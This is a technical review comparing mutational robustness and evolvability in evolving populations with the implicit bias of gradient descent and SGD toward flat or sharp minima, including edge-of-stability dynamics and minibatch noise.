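Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, calculated how long it takes for a particular beneficial phenotype to first appear in a population. A phenotype is the shape or trait that a genotype produces. In their model of N individuals, each offspring mutates with probability μ, and a fraction q of mutations are neutral. The other mutations lead to one of K phenotypes that the genotype can reach in a single step. These K are chosen at random from P possible phenotypes. The beneficial phenotype is the one of the P that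 becomes the fittest after the environment changes.

If K equals P, every genotype can reach every phenotype, and robustness always slows adaptation. The population produces Nμ mutants per generation, a share 1 − q of them are not neutral, and one in K of those has the right phenotype. The average wait is therefore

K / (Nμ(1 − q))

generations. With the values that Draghi and colleagues used, N = 10,000, μ = 0.001 and K = 100, this is 10 generations if no mutations are neutral, 20 if half are, and 100 if 90% are. Neutral mutations only waste attempts here, because they don't open up anything that was out of reach before.

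The result changes when K is smaller than P. Suppose each genotype can reach 5 of 100 phenotypes. If no mutations are neutral and all other phenotypes were lethal before the change, the population consists of a single genotype. There is a 95% chance that this genotype cannot reach the new best phenotype, in which case the population never finds it. If all mutations are neutral, the population never finds it either, because no mutation changes the phenotype. The wait must therefore be shortest when only some mutations are neutral.

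Robustness has two opposing effects in this case. Each generation, neutral mutations create about NμqK/P individuals that are one mutation away from the beneficial phenotype, and this number rises with q. But each of these individuals produces that phenotype with probability μ(1 − q)/K, which falls as q rises. The best level of robustness is higher when K is a smaller fraction of P, because the population then has to go through more genotypes before reaching one that can mutate to the beneficial phenotype.

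The model makes the strong assumptions that a neutral mutation replaces all K reachable phenotypes with a new random selection, that K does not depend on q, that K and q are the same for every genotype on the network, and that other phenotypes are generally lethal. Draghi and colleagues relaxed each assumption and still found that the wait could be shortest at intermediate robustness. To check whether K is smaller than P in practice, they studied RNA sequences of 40 letters and estimated that K is about 19, that P is over 60,000, and that a neutral mutation replaces about 30% of the reachable shapes. Simulated RNA populations also did best at intermediate robustness.

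The best level of robustness depends heavily on how genotypes produce phenotypes. Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023), in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, modelled organisms in which the same genes control several types of cell. A mutation that improves one cell type often damages another. Evolvability peaked when about 99% of mutations were neutral, compared with about 50% in a classical neutral-network model. With less robustness, a beneficial mutation was too unlikely to spread through the population.

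### Experiments with a virus

Researchers have used phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria, to test whether robust populations adapt faster. The populations came from an earlier experiment by Montville and colleagues, who grew three populations for 300 generations with about one virus for every 500 bacterial cells, and three others with five viruses per cell. When several viruses infect the same cell, one virus's working proteins can make up for another's defective ones, so selection for robustness weakens. The populations grown with five viruses per cell became more sensitive to mutation, or "brittle".

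McBride and colleagues reported in 2008 that lineages from the robust populations adapted better to heat than lineages from the brittle ones. They had started each lineage from a single virus, so each began with little genetic variation. Goldhill, Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with samples of the whole populations in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6* (2014). They heated each population to 45°C for five minutes a day for ten days, with about five generations between treatments. The robust and brittle populations survived heat equally well at the start. By day six, all three robust populations had improved, while the brittle ones had barely changed.

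By day ten, one brittle population had caught up with the robust ones. It had acquired a mutation in a protein that the virus uses to break through the bacterial cell wall. The same mutation had spread through all of two robust populations and part of the third. It was rare or absent in the other two brittle populations, which survived less well at 45°C and above. The robust populations thus seem to have acquired the most useful mutation sooner and more reliably.

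The comparison involves only three populations of each kind, and the two kinds had lived under different conditions for 300 generations, so they may differ in more than robustness. Goldhill and colleagues also say the mechanism remains unclear. They mention a 2009 study of another virus, vesicular stomatitis virus, in which Cuevas and colleagues found no benefit from robustness. The title of that study links low robustness to increased adaptability to a new host.

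### When the drift toward robustness costs time

Wagner's comparison between shapes doesn't show whether the drift slows a search, because the drift moves a population toward more robust genotypes on the same network without making the network larger. Only a comparison on the same network, such as Bullock's, isolates the drift's effect.

Whether robustness slows search depends largely on whether neutral mutations bring new variants within reach. In the counting problem, a genotype with 60 ones has thousands of neutral relatives within a few mutations, but none of them is one mutation away from anything new, so gathering in this region can only delay discovery. In RNA, neutral mutations keep changing which shapes are one mutation away, so a population that loses fewer offspring can explore more shapes even if each sequence has fewer of them nearby. Robustness would also have no benefit in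 the model by Draghi and colleagues if neutral mutations never changed which phenotypes were reachable.

Where neutral mutations do help, the effect of the drift towards robustness depends on how robust the population already is. Draghi and colleagues found that when robustness (q) varies across a network, the population's average q predicts the wait for adaptation. More robustness then shortens the wait until the average reaches the best level, and lengthens it beyond that. In the RNA simulations by van Nimwegen and colleagues, the drift raised the neutral share of mutations from 22% to 29%. If the best level there were near 50%, the drift would have sped up the search. The comparison is rough because the two models treat the reachable phenotypes differently.

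Robustness can slow the search more when no neutral path leads to a better solution. The population then has to cross a fitness valley through harmful mutations, and robust genotypes produce fewer of these. Lenski and colleagues suggest that harmful mutations can also be better stepping stones than neutral ones, since a mutation may be neutral because it affects nothing important. But harmful mutants die out faster, so it is unclear which kind contributes more.

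Draghi and colleagues found that a larger population or a higher mutation rate makes robustness more likely to lengthen the wait for a particular phenotype, but also more likely to increase the variety of mutants. Large populations with many mutations already contain many different genotypes, so they gain less from extra neutral mutations. The tendency to evolve robustness is also strongest in these populations.

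## Does gradient descent without noise avoid sharp regions?

Gradient descent has no competing lineages, so if it avoids sharp regions, it must be because of how its steps respond to curvature. This response is easiest to study in full-batch training, where each step uses the gradient over all the training examples, so there is no gradient noise.

At a distance x from a minimum, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope of the loss is about λx, so one step takes x to

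x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so the run jumps back and forth across the valley but still closes in on the bottom. When λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1 and every jump lands farther out than the last. Each eigenvector direction follows this rule separately, so a minimum is stable only if its largest eigenvalue is below 2/η. (In this section, "sharpness" always means the largest eigenvalue.)

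In the two-weight model, a learning rate of 0.1 sets the sharpness limit at 20. At (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, each step multiplies the error across the curve of minima by 0.8. At (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is 100.01, each step multiplies it by about −9. A run that starts at (10, 0.101), with almost no loss, has a loss above 1,900 after four steps and then diverges. The limit therefore rules out the minimum at (10, 0.1), but gradient descent at this rate can still settle at any minimum whose larger weight is below about 4.47, so it won't necessarily reach (1, 1).

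### What full-batch training does

The usual advice was to choose a learning rate η small enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al.) gave the first systematic evidence that real training doesn't work this way, though others had noticed or conjectured parts of the pattern before 2021.

In their main example, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening, but never reached the limit of 600. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and training then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably. About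 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over longer periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

VGG-19, a standard image classifier, was trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset using an approximation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which never becomes unstable. Its sharpness rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,227.6. With a learning rate of 0.16, gradient descent is stable only while sharpness is below 12.5, yet the network still trained successfully at that rate. It took 329 steps, whereas any learning rate low enough to keep sharpness below that rate's stability limit would have needed at least 16,622.

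Training with momentum also tests whether the stability limit determines where sharpness levels off. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, which changes the limit. For the most common version, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η when β is 0.9. The sharpness rose to this new limit and levelled off there. A level that depended only on the network and the data should not have moved in this way.

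The pattern held for eleven architectures on the small image set, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and for a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) on a language task. But sharpness rose much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy datasets. In some networks that used both squared error and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, sharpness fell steeply at the start and never recovered. Progressive sharpening is therefore a common tendency of neural networks, not a general property of gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know why it occurs.

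### How a run comes back from instability

If the loss were exactly quadratic, a run above the limit would diverge. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the recovery by the cubic term in the loss's Taylor expansion, which describes how curvature changes from place to place.

Suppose gradient descent is jumping between two points on opposite sides of a valley, each a distance x from the floor along the sharpest direction. If the sharpness is S, the loss at these points is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor. Moving along the valley to a place where S is smaller reduces this extra loss. Over two successive steps, the movements across the valley largely cancel, but both steps also move the weights toward lower sharpness, and those movements add up. Random noise in the weights raises the loss in a similar way, but it perturbs them in every direction, while the oscillation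 perturbs them along only one.

Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. In simplified form, the equations are

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy)x

y_new ≈ y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows. For example, with η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the oscillation grows by 2% per step and doubles about every 35 steps, so a tiny oscillation can take hundreds of steps to affect the loss. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the change in y given by the second equation becomes negative, so the sharpness falls. Once it falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can start again.

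This feedback is called self-stabilisation. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In their tests on two small image networks and a small transformer, the real runs stayed close to the path predicted by this constrained problem and moved steadily away from the path that infinitely small steps would take. In one run, with η = 2/100, the network became unstable after about 2,200 steps, and its sharpness then hovered near 100.

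The theory assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is above the limit at a time. In practice, several eigenvalues reach the limit one after another, and training then looks much more chaotic. The basic equations also failed in some experiments, especially with the logistic loss, so Damian and colleagues developed a more general version for those cases.

The two-weight model also recovers if it starts only moderately above the limit. This run uses η = 0.1 and starts at (5, 0.21), close to a minimum with sharpness 25.04.

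| Step | Product w₁w₂ (target 1) | Loss | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.0013 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.033 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 2.28 | 0.82 | 25.0 |
| 12 | 5.09 | 8.4 | 21.5 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 1.002 | 0.000001 | 12.8 |

The run ends near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. At a minimum, the sharpness equals the trace. In this model, each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error w₁w₂ − 1. Large errors therefore make the weights more equal, and minima with more equal weights are flatter.

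The sharpness in this run ends well below its limit of 20, unlike in the large networks. This model has almost no progressive sharpening near a minimum, so the sharpness barely rises again after it falls. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note the same difference between deep networks, where the sharpness ends just below 2/η, and simpler problems such as matrix factorisation, where it often ends further below.

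### Why the curvature averages 2/η

Self-stabilisation explains what happens near the limit, while *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) derives a result about a whole run from how much the loss changes at each step.

Write d for a step and r for a weighted average of the curvature along it. Since d = −η∇L, the slope alone would lower the loss by |d|²/η, while the curvature raises it by ½r|d|². The change in loss is therefore

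−½|d|² · (2/η − r)

A step lowers the loss if r is below 2/η and raises it if r is above. Adding up all the steps gives

average of r = 2/η − 2 · (total fall in loss)/E

where E is the sum of all the squared step lengths, and the average gives longer steps more weight. Suppose η = 0.5, so the limit is 4, and the loss falls by 1 in total. If E is 1, the average curvature is 2. If E is 100, it is 3.98. A run that keeps taking sizeable steps while its loss has only a limited distance left to fall must therefore have an average curvature close to 2/η along those steps. Litman trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at this learning rate, and both the curvature along the steps and the sharpness settled near 4.

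Litman presents this as the reason training moves toward 2/η from any starting point, but the result only implies this if E becomes large. In the two-weight model with η = 0.1, a run from (0.5, 0.5) converges smoothly to (1, 1). Its squared steps total about 0.03, and its sharpness ends at 2, far below the limit of 20. The formula also doesn't explain why neural networks get sharper before they reach the limit. Litman acknowledges that the formula doesn't predict how long training stays at the limit, and that it requires a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation unless they are smoothed.

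### A ceiling on sharpness, not a search for flatness

The strongest evidence that the limit caps the sharpness comes from an experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only near the new limit of 300. If gradient descent favoured flat regions, a smaller learning rate might have slowed its movement towards them, but it shouldn't have made the sharpness rise.

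The two-weight model is consistent with this. If the run from (5, 0.21) uses η = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit is 200 and the run settles almost where it started, with a sharpness of 25.0. It doesn't move along the curve toward (1, 1), although the minima along the way are flatter and have the same loss. Even at η = 0.1, the run stops at a sharpness of 12.8, which is 10.8 above the lowest of any solution. Instability moved that run to a flatter minimum, but only until the oscillation died out.

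This differs from the drift of a large population through a neutral network, which continues until the population reaches its long-run distribution. The mutation rate affects only the speed of that drift, whereas the learning rate sets the ceiling on sharpness. The ceiling is more like survival of the flattest, where robust types outcompete fragile ones only once the mutation rate is high enough. But that comparison is also imperfect, because an unstable run of gradient descent has no competitor.

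Capping the largest eigenvalue also gives only limited protection against random changes to the weights, because their effect depends on the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues keep rising until they too level off near 2/η. If the largest eigenvalue is already at a limit of 200 and nine others rise from 50 to 200, the trace grows by 1,350, so the network becomes less robust to random noise while its sharpness stays the same.

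### Do instabilities leave lasting flatness?

Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts at the University of Oxford argue that repeated instabilities do more than limit sharpness. Their paper, *Training instabilities favor flatter solutions in gradient descent*, appeared in *Neural Networks* in 2026 after two earlier versions. The university's announcement, *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, describes the instabilities as guiding models toward flatter regions.

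The most relevant experiment is in the first version of *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024). They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, at a high learning rate, then cut the rate to 0.01 at different points. After the cut, sharpness peaked at a lower value when the initial rate had been higher or had lasted longer. If the high rate had only held sharpness down temporarily, the peak should have been the same after every cut. Small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern in their final sharpness.

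The two-weight model shows how such an effect can last. Once instability has moved the run to the minimum with sharpness 12.8, cutting the learning rate doesn't return it to a sharpness of 25. In larger networks, however, the final solutions could also be flatter because a longer first phase usually leaves less loss to remove afterwards, and therefore less training during which the sharpness can rise. The experiment shows that the training path affects the final sharpness, but it doesn't show that instability alone made the solutions flatter.

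The proposed mechanism is that the sharpest directions rotate. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (Wang and Roberts, 2025) shows that in a two-weight model, the sharpest direction (the leading eigenvector) turns toward the more sensitive weight when training is stable and away from it when training is unstable. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, one cycle of instability began at step 131, the curvature fell rapidly near step 149, and training was stable again by step 154. The leading eigenvectors rotated during such cycles, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value reversed the rotation.

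But rotation alone doesn't explain why the network should end up somewhere flatter, and Wang and Roberts call the link between the two a conjecture. To derive a flatness bias, they model the finer curvature of the loss as changing at random, upward as often as downward, with larger changes the further the run is above the stability limit. They also assume that these changes stop once training is stable. A run in this model keeps moving until it reaches a region flat enough for stable training, so part of the bias comes directly from the assumption that the changes stop there.

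They also question the assumption by Damian and colleagues that ordinary descent keeps pushing the sharpness up (α > 0), since they found that α was often negative during instabilities in their own runs. This result may be compatible with the assumption, because Damian and colleagues assume α > 0 for the path with the oscillation removed. For the oscillating run itself, their equations also predict a push toward lower sharpness once the oscillation is large enough.

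In the 2024 experiments, Wang and Roberts trained hundreds of small networks until they classified more than 99.99% of the training examples correctly. Accuracy on held-out images barely changed with the learning rate below the stability limit, improved above it, and fell again at extremely high rates. They also trained a standard network, ResNet20, on a larger set made from altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy rose from 83.66% at η = 0.1 to 87.32% at η = 3.2, and training diverged at 6.4. They didn't measure the stability limit for this network. They also report preliminary evidence that sharpness can fail to distinguish better models from worse ones when the learning rate is the same, so the higher accuracy may not come from flatness itself.

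## Does minibatch noise push training toward flat regions?

Full-batch gradient descent can settle at any minimum where its steps are stable, even if flatter minima with the same loss lie nearby. Minibatch training can keep moving after that point. Each step follows the gradient of a different small sample, and these gradients usually aren't zero where the full gradient is. This extra movement could favour flat minima, sharp ones or neither. (In this section, "sharpness" means the trace of the Hessian unless the text says otherwise.)

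### A slow drift in the two-weight model

Suppose the two-weight model trains on the input 1, whose correct output is 1, but each step adds random noise to the label, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Let e be the model's output minus the noisy label. As before, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²e². Without noise, e goes to zero as the model fits the example, and the weights stop becoming more equal. But with noisy labels, e² still averages about 0.25 after the model has fit the example, so the difference between the squared weights keeps shrinking until the weights reach (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

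The drift is slow. With η = 0.1, each step removes about 0.25% of the difference, so the difference falls to 37% of its starting value in about 400 steps. With η = 0.01, this takes about 40,000 steps. Fitting the example is much faster. Near the minimum (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25, a step with η = 0.1 removes 42.5% of the error in the product w₁w₂. A learning rate ten times smaller makes fitting about ten times slower but the drift a hundred times slower. Larger minibatches also slow the drift. Averaging 100 noisy labels divides the variance by 100, so the same drift takes about 40,000 steps with η = 0.1 and about four million with η = 0.01.

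To first order, the noise moves the weights only across the curve of minima. The weights drift along the curve because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight takes larger random steps. Random steps raise a weight's average square, so the smaller weight's square grows more. The pull back toward the curve then reduces both squares by the same amount.

This drift resembles that of a large population on a neutral network more closely than the 2/η limit does. The noise level changes how fast the run reaches (1, 1), much as the mutation rate changes only the speed of a large population's drift. (Very strong noise can instead hold the weights near zero, an effect called stochastic collapse.)

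Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a general version for any network where multiplying some weights by a factor and dividing others by it leaves the output unchanged. They also compare three kinds of training on a two-weight model. With very small full-batch steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant, while under SGD it decays to zero. When they instead add equal random noise to both weights, it drifts without limit. This last kind of noise most resembles mutation, but without selection it doesn't lead a single network to flat minima.

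In larger networks, SGD balances the gradient noise between layers, but this doesn't necessarily make the layers' weights equal in size. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to copy its input from noisy labels. The two layers' weights became only roughly equal in size, while the noise terms in the group's theory balanced exactly.

The drift happens only if some error remains after training has fitted the data. If the labels are exact and the network fits every example, all the minibatch gradients are zero at every minimum, so SGD stops at the first one it reaches.

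### A penalty on gradient fluctuation

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a similar effect for networks in general. Their argument begins with full-batch training. If the weights moved continuously down the slope for a time η, the slope would change along the way, and they would end at approximately

θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

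A gradient descent step leaves out the last term. A continuous path can match the actual steps only if it descends a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)|∇L|². The correction has this form because H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|².

In minibatch training, each step starts from a point that the previous minibatches have already shifted. Averaging over every order in which the minibatches could come, Smith and colleagues find that SGD approximately follows the slope of

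L + (η/4) · (mean of |∇L_B|²)

where L_B is the loss on one minibatch. The mean splits into two parts:

mean of |∇L_B|² = |∇L|² + mean of |∇L_B − ∇L|²

The first part is zero at every minimum, so it can't favour one minimum over another. The second part is the gradient fluctuation, which measures how much the gradient varies between minibatches. It can differ between minima with the same loss, and SGD then moves toward the minima where it is lower.

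In the two-weight model with noisy labels, the fluctuation at a minimum is 0.25 times the sharpness, w₁² + w₂². The penalty is therefore smallest at the flattest minimum, and moving down its slope reproduces the drift of 0.25% per step at η = 0.1.

The derivation describes the average of many runs and reveals little about any single run. It also requires the learning rate times the number of minibatches per pass through the data to be small. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100 and η = 0.1, this product is 50, and Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. But they report that adding the penalty explicitly at a small learning rate can improve test accuracy, which suggests that it captures part of what larger learning rates do. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analyses one step at a time and finds that each step approximately descends its own minibatch's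 loss plus η/4 times that minibatch's squared gradient.

The penalty may not carry over to other training methods. Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight, has a corresponding term based on a different measure of gradient size. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), this term can penalise large gradients, but it typically makes them harder to reduce.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a sharpness penalty. At large learning rates, the penalty weighs large Hessian eigenvalues more heavily than small ones. The two-weight model has a similar effect. At a minimum with sharpness 10 and η = 0.1, the output fluctuates as much as the labels, so the average of e² doubles to 0.5 and the drift is twice as fast.

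An earlier analysis, *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), explains the drift by separating directions with curvature from those without it. In directions with curvature, the pull back to the minimum keeps the random movement within a distance proportional to √η. No such pull acts in the other directions, so a small average push can accumulate and the weights can travel a long way after the training error reaches zero.

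### Does a random walk settle in quiet places?

There is a simpler argument for a drift toward low gradient noise, which treats SGD as a random walk whose steps are larger in some places than in others. Suppose a walker on a line leaves position i at a rate rᵢ and is equally likely to go left or right. In the long run, as much traffic must pass from i to i + 1 as passes back. If pᵢ is the share of time at i, then

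pᵢrᵢ = pᵢ₊₁rᵢ₊₁

The walker therefore spends half as much time at a position it leaves twice as quickly. For SGD, this suggests that training tends to move toward parameter settings where the gradient varies less between minibatches.

But slow movement in a region does not by itself make things collect there. Air molecules deep in a pile of rocks can't get far, yet at a uniform temperature the air there is no denser than in the open room, because the rocks block molecules from entering the pile as much as from leaving it. The small populations in the three-position example behave the same way.

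A random walker spends more time where the noise is weaker if its rate of movement depends only on where each step begins. SGD works this way because it computes each gradient at the step's starting point. If the rate between two positions is instead the same in both directions, as with the rocks, the walker spends equal time at each. For the two-weight model with noisy labels, the random-walk calculation gives exactly the same push as the gradient penalty, although the two can differ in other networks.

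However, a minimum can be flat without having low gradient noise. A network might predict some examples very well and others very badly, and small changes to its weights might barely affect either set of predictions. The minimum would then be flat, but gradients could still vary between minibatches because the errors on the badly predicted examples are large.

### Sharp valleys and noise across them

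An older explanation is that noise knocks training out of sharp minima and into flat ones. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives a recent version, in which loss barriers separate the minima. In the long run, the probability of finding SGD at a setting θ is proportional to exp(−(B/η)L(θ)), where B is the minibatch size. Wider valleys therefore get more of the probability. If two equally deep valleys are identical except that the second has 100 times lower curvature in one direction, the second is ten times as wide in that direction and gets ten times the probability. The paper measures flatness after rescaling the Hessian by how strongly changes in the weights affect the network's predictions.

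That result applies only to runs long enough to cross the barriers many times, and crossings become exponentially rarer as the barriers get higher relative to the noise. It also may not describe the landscape of large networks. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) points to evidence that low-loss regions are connected without barriers, so training mostly moves through long valleys.

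Their simplest model is a valley whose floor runs along x and whose curvature across the floor is λ(x). The loss is

L(x, y) = ½λ(x)y²

so every point with y = 0 is a minimum. Noise keeps the run away from the floor, which makes the loss higher where the valley is narrow and pushes the run toward wider places. This is the same sideways push as in self-stabilisation, but here noise maintains the movement across the valley even when the steps are stable. Noise along the valley works against the push by spreading the run out. If the noise variance across the valley is κ times the variance along it, the share of time that the run spends near x is proportional to

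λ(x)^(−κ/2)

Training spends twice as long in a stretch with a quarter of the curvature when the noise is equal in both directions (κ = 1), and about 1,000 times as long when κ is 10.

Gradient noise tends to be stronger in directions of high curvature. For squared error, one example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output. Near a good fit, these output gradients also determine the Hessian. So if the size of the errors is unrelated to the inputs, the noise covariance is roughly proportional to the Hessian. In the two-weight model with noisy labels, it is exactly 0.25 times the Hessian at every minimum. Yang and colleagues cite several measurements of this relationship in real networks, but they build it into their own models.

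They also studied a valley whose flattest point does not have the lowest loss. In one simulation, the curvature was 8 at the global minimum and 7 at the flattest points, where the loss was 0.004 higher. With little noise, SGD went to the global minimum. Above a threshold, it settled in flatter places with slightly higher training loss, which resembles survival of the flattest. With too much noise, it diverged. SGD took much longer to reach its final position when the noise was near the threshold. Above the threshold, stronger noise shortened the search until SGD came close to diverging.

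### When low fluctuation means a sharper minimum

In the two-weight model, the minimum with the least gradient fluctuation is also the flattest. Xu and colleagues show in their 2026 solvable model that these two minima can differ when a network has more than one output. They study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, and assume that SGD minimises the loss plus the fluctuation penalty. Under this assumption, SGD with a very small learning rate reaches the minimum with the least fluctuation.

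The connection between fluctuation and sharpness follows from a short calculation. For each output j, let tⱼ be the average squared length of that output's gradient with respect to the weights. For squared error near a good fit, the sharpness T is the sum of all the tⱼ. The gradient of the loss on one example adds up each output's gradient times its error. If the remaining errors are independent label noise with variance vⱼ on output j, the cross terms average to zero. The mean squared gradient S is therefore

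S = Σⱼ vⱼtⱼ, while T = Σⱼ tⱼ

Replacing every vⱼ by the smallest variance, or by the largest, gives

v_min · T ≤ S ≤ v_max · T

The paper prints this inequality with S and T exchanged. If the noise on different outputs is correlated, the smallest and largest eigenvalues of its covariance matrix replace v_min and v_max. When all the variances are equal, S is a fixed multiple of T, and the minimum with the least fluctuation is also the flattest. When the variances are very unequal, the inequality allows S to fall while T rises.

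This happens in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each output should copy a different input, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. The label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. Each signal passes through two weights whose product must be 1, and the four cross-connections are zero.

| Solution | Weights for the quiet output | Weights for the noisy output | Sharpness T | Fluctuation S |
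|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 | 404 |
| Least fluctuation | 0.38 and 2.67 | 1.19 and 0.84 | 18.7 | 313 |

The cross-connections cause the difference. The connection from the first hidden unit to the noisy output has zero weight at the minimum, but it still has a gradient, equal to the noisy output's error times the hidden unit's activity. Making the first hidden unit less active reduces the noise in this gradient, so the unit's incoming weight shrinks to 0.38. Its weight to the quiet output must then grow to 2.67 to keep the product at 1, which makes the minimum sharper.

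For very deep networks with two outputs, Xu and colleagues estimate that SGD selects solutions about max(σ, 1/σ) times as sharp as the flattest possible ones, where σ is the ratio of the two noise standard deviations. Their exact formulas give a ratio of (1 + σ)²/(4σ), which grows in the same way but is about a quarter as large when the noise is very unequal. For σ = 100, the exact ratio is about 25.

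The model also explains why label noise leads to flat minima in earlier proofs. Xu and colleagues note that those proofs covered single-output networks, which can't have unequal noise across outputs.

They tested the prediction in several kinds of network. In a three-layer linear network with two outputs, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to both outputs, or 10 to one and 0.1 to the other. Equal noise led to the minimum sharpness that the theory predicts, while unequal noise made the sharpness rise during training. Two-layer ReLU networks also became sharper under unequal noise, both on artificial data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the MNIST test, the noise was ten times as strong for five of the ten classes as for the others.

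More unequal noise also generally led to sharper solutions in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and in small transformers. This held with both squared error and cross-entropy. The increase in sharpness levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs that ended before reaching the sharpest minima. The transformers had only one attention layer followed by four hidden units, so the tests don't show how large the effect is in practical models.

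When the team switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpness stopped rising. This is the clearest evidence that minibatch noise causes the sharpening, because if the slope of the full loss had been driving it, the sharpness should have kept rising after the switch.

Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may contribute to sharpening in language models, because common words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are less certain. They don't test this on real text. Their theory describes where SGD ends up but not how fast it gets there. It includes only the leading effect of the learning rate and assumes stable training, so it doesn't cover the edge of stability. They say the preference for sharp solutions might weaken again at very large learning rates.

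The pull toward flat minima is therefore indirect. Ferretti and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated populations, where random environments favoured genotypes with reliable fitness, and these happened to lie in flat regions. In both cases, the pull toward flatness depends on whether flat regions also have low variability.

### Why SGD settles below 2/η

Minibatch noise has another effect when training is close to the stability limit. There, sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, levels off near 2/η in full-batch training but at a lower value in SGD, especially with small minibatches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations.

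Only the equation for x, the distance from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, changes:

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

Here y is still the sharpness minus 2/η, and ζ is the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, with variance σ_u². The sharpness stays level on average only if the average of x² is 2α/β, where α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The noise adds η²σ_u² to the average of x² at every step. The rest of the movement must therefore shrink to make room for it, which requires y to be negative. Solving for the average gives

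y ≈ −ηβσ_u² / (4α)

Without noise, the oscillation becomes large enough to reduce the sharpness only after the run becomes unstable. Noise keeps the run moving across the valley even below the limit, so this movement starts reducing the sharpness earlier. Averaging over more examples makes σ_u² smaller, so the gap should shrink in proportion to one over the minibatch size.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. In a fully connected network, sharpness levelled off at about 208 in full-batch training, 207 with minibatches of 1,000 and 191 with minibatches of 50. In a convolutional network, which is commonly used for images, it levelled off at 202 in full-batch training and 131 with minibatches of 50. For the fully connected network, the gap shrank in proportion to minibatch size to the power −1.27, somewhat faster than the predicted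 power of −1.

The experiments support the predicted trend in the gap more strongly than its predicted size. The predicted size depends heavily on how one measures α, so Liao and colleagues rescaled the predictions to match the measured gap at a minibatch size of 50 and then compared how the two changed. The formula also relies on α, β and the sharpest direction staying constant once the sharpness has levelled off, and on x² and y being nearly uncorrelated.

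SGD can be close to instability even when sharpness is below 2/η. As *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains, each step responds to the curvature of its own minibatch's loss, which can differ from that of the full loss. Andreyev and Beneventano earlier identified a better indicator, batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of the minibatch loss along that minibatch's own gradient. It levels off near 2/η even when the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian stays lower.

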